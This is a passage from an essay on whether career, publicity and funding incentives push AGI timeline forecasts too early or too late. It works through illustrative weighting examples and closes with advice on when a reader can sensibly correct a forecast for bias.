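People who think forecasts are too late on balance usually rely on something like the headcount weighting. Two thirds of the respondents to the AAAI's poll were academics, who have the most reason to fear looking foolish. Forecasters also adopt one another's caution. Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time than the surveys suggested, partly out of deference to colleagues, so anyone who averaged his date with a professor's would have counted some of the same caution twice. Forecasts about mathematics and tests since 2021 were also mostly too late, as we would expect if this view were right.

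Those errors are its weakest support, because superforecasters, who have little career stake in AI, made larger errors than the experts. The interviews with researchers are better evidence, but they show people avoiding the subject of AGI. We don't know how many years, if any, that avoidance adds to a professor's answer in an anonymous survey.

The argument for a net push toward early dates starts with publicity. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates get more of it. Someone who expects AGI in ten years is more worried than someone who expects it in 100, so has more reason to write a book about it. Even neutral writers can produce the same effect. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. Those who expect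 it later may leave it out, and then anyone collecting predictions will find only the early ones.

People who compile predictions can add to the bias toward early dates. Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor bet against it, but the collection that AI Impacts studied recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and very roughly estimated that publicity makes the median predicted date less than a decade too early.

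AI Impacts estimated that the bias from optimists choosing to work in AI research was much larger, "roughly decades". That estimate has held up poorly, because forecasts have since moved much closer to the AGI researchers' median of 2033 than to the outsiders' 2101. AI Impacts had warned that expertise might explain the gap between the two groups, and a reader who corrected only for optimism would probably have moved their forecast in the wrong direction.

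Both arguments depend on the weights and on distortions that nobody has measured. Suppose a reader accepts the invented numbers as best guesses, but thinks each group's distortion could easily be five years higher or lower (a standard deviation of 5, independent between groups). She still has to decide how to weight the groups. If she weights them by headcount, she can be 84% sure that the net bias is toward late dates, but if she weights them by attention, she can be only 65% sure that it is toward early ones.

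Past forecasts can't show whether the incentives cancel either, because the differences between groups of forecasters change. In 2022 superforecasters expected slower progress on AI tests than experts did. In spring 2026 their median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years before the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Moving superforecasters' dates earlier to correct for the 2022 gap would therefore no longer have made sense in 2026.

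So the net direction of the incentives is unknown for forecasters as a whole. The case for a push toward earlier dates is somewhat stronger for the forecasts that reach the public, because it rests partly on how publicity works and doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or afraid.

### From a fringe topic to a funded one

The balance of incentives has probably shifted toward shorter timelines since AGI became a large business. In 2015, a young researcher who talked about AGI risked her reputation and had few other employers if she lost her post. Today, the same opinion could help her get a well-paid job at an AI company. Epoch AI estimates that the combined revenue of the leading American AI companies grew about 4.8-fold in 2025.

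Money changes both how biased each group's forecasts are and how many forecasters each group has. Suppose the academics' bias in the invented example falls from +5 to +2 years as AGI becomes respectable, and the company staff's grows from −4 to −6. Companies also hire many academics, so academics become 65% of forecasters and company staff 25%. The net bias drops from +4.0 to +0.2 years. Money has then moved the average forecast almost four years earlier and made it more accurate, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

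*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. It also notes that promoters describe AGI as both imminent, which justifies investment now, and a long-term certainty, which a missed date can't disprove. But one of its own examples suggests that money can have little effect. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 in 2011, when the company was a small start-up. In June 2025 his co-founder Demis Hassabis, by then running Google's AI research, said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Fourteen years and a huge increase in funding separate the two statements, but only two years separate the dates. (Two founders of one company can't stand for everyone else, and Legg had a start-up to promote even in 2011.)

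For most people, the financial incentives and the evidence appeared at the same time. The forecast date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT had made AGI easier to believe in and easier to discuss in public. No survey from those years can separate these two effects.

### What a reader can adjust

Correcting a forecast for bias helps only if the correction is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the bias. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI progress will probably be slower than company leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years", since the leaders have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. If their dates are four years too early, adding three years reduces the error to one year. If their dates are only one year too early, adding three years makes them two years too late, which is worse than leaving them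 uncorrected.

When the bias is uncertain, the best correction is the expected bias, but this can reduce the error only slightly. A reader who accepts the attention weighting, and is uncertain by five years about each group's bias, should add 1.2 years to the average forecast. That reduces the typical error due to incentives from 3.3 years to 3.1.

Other adjustments don't require her to guess the size of a bias. She can give less weight to a date offered without reasoning by someone with a strong incentive, and count five colleagues who repeat their chief executive's date as one forecast. She can also allow for how a question was asked, or replace a number she doubts in a published model.

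A reader should not adjust a forecast for bias if she knows only that a motive exists, if the forecaster has already corrected for it, or if she can think of an equally good motive on the other side. A commenter on *Caution On Bias Arguments* proposes a more useful way to raise a suspicion of bias, which is to name a particular fact the forecaster's position may have led them to miss and point them to a source for it. For example, a professor might not have seen what the newest coding agents can do, and an engineer at an AI company might not know why hospitals take so long to adopt software.

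Forecasters in the 2025 survey analysed by Epoch AI did worse because they tried to correct for other people's incentives. They had to predict the best score an AI would get on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking contests. Many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores because these might attract scrutiny, which is partly why the median forecast was only 62%. The incentive was plausible, but the companies reported their results anyway, and the best score was 82%.
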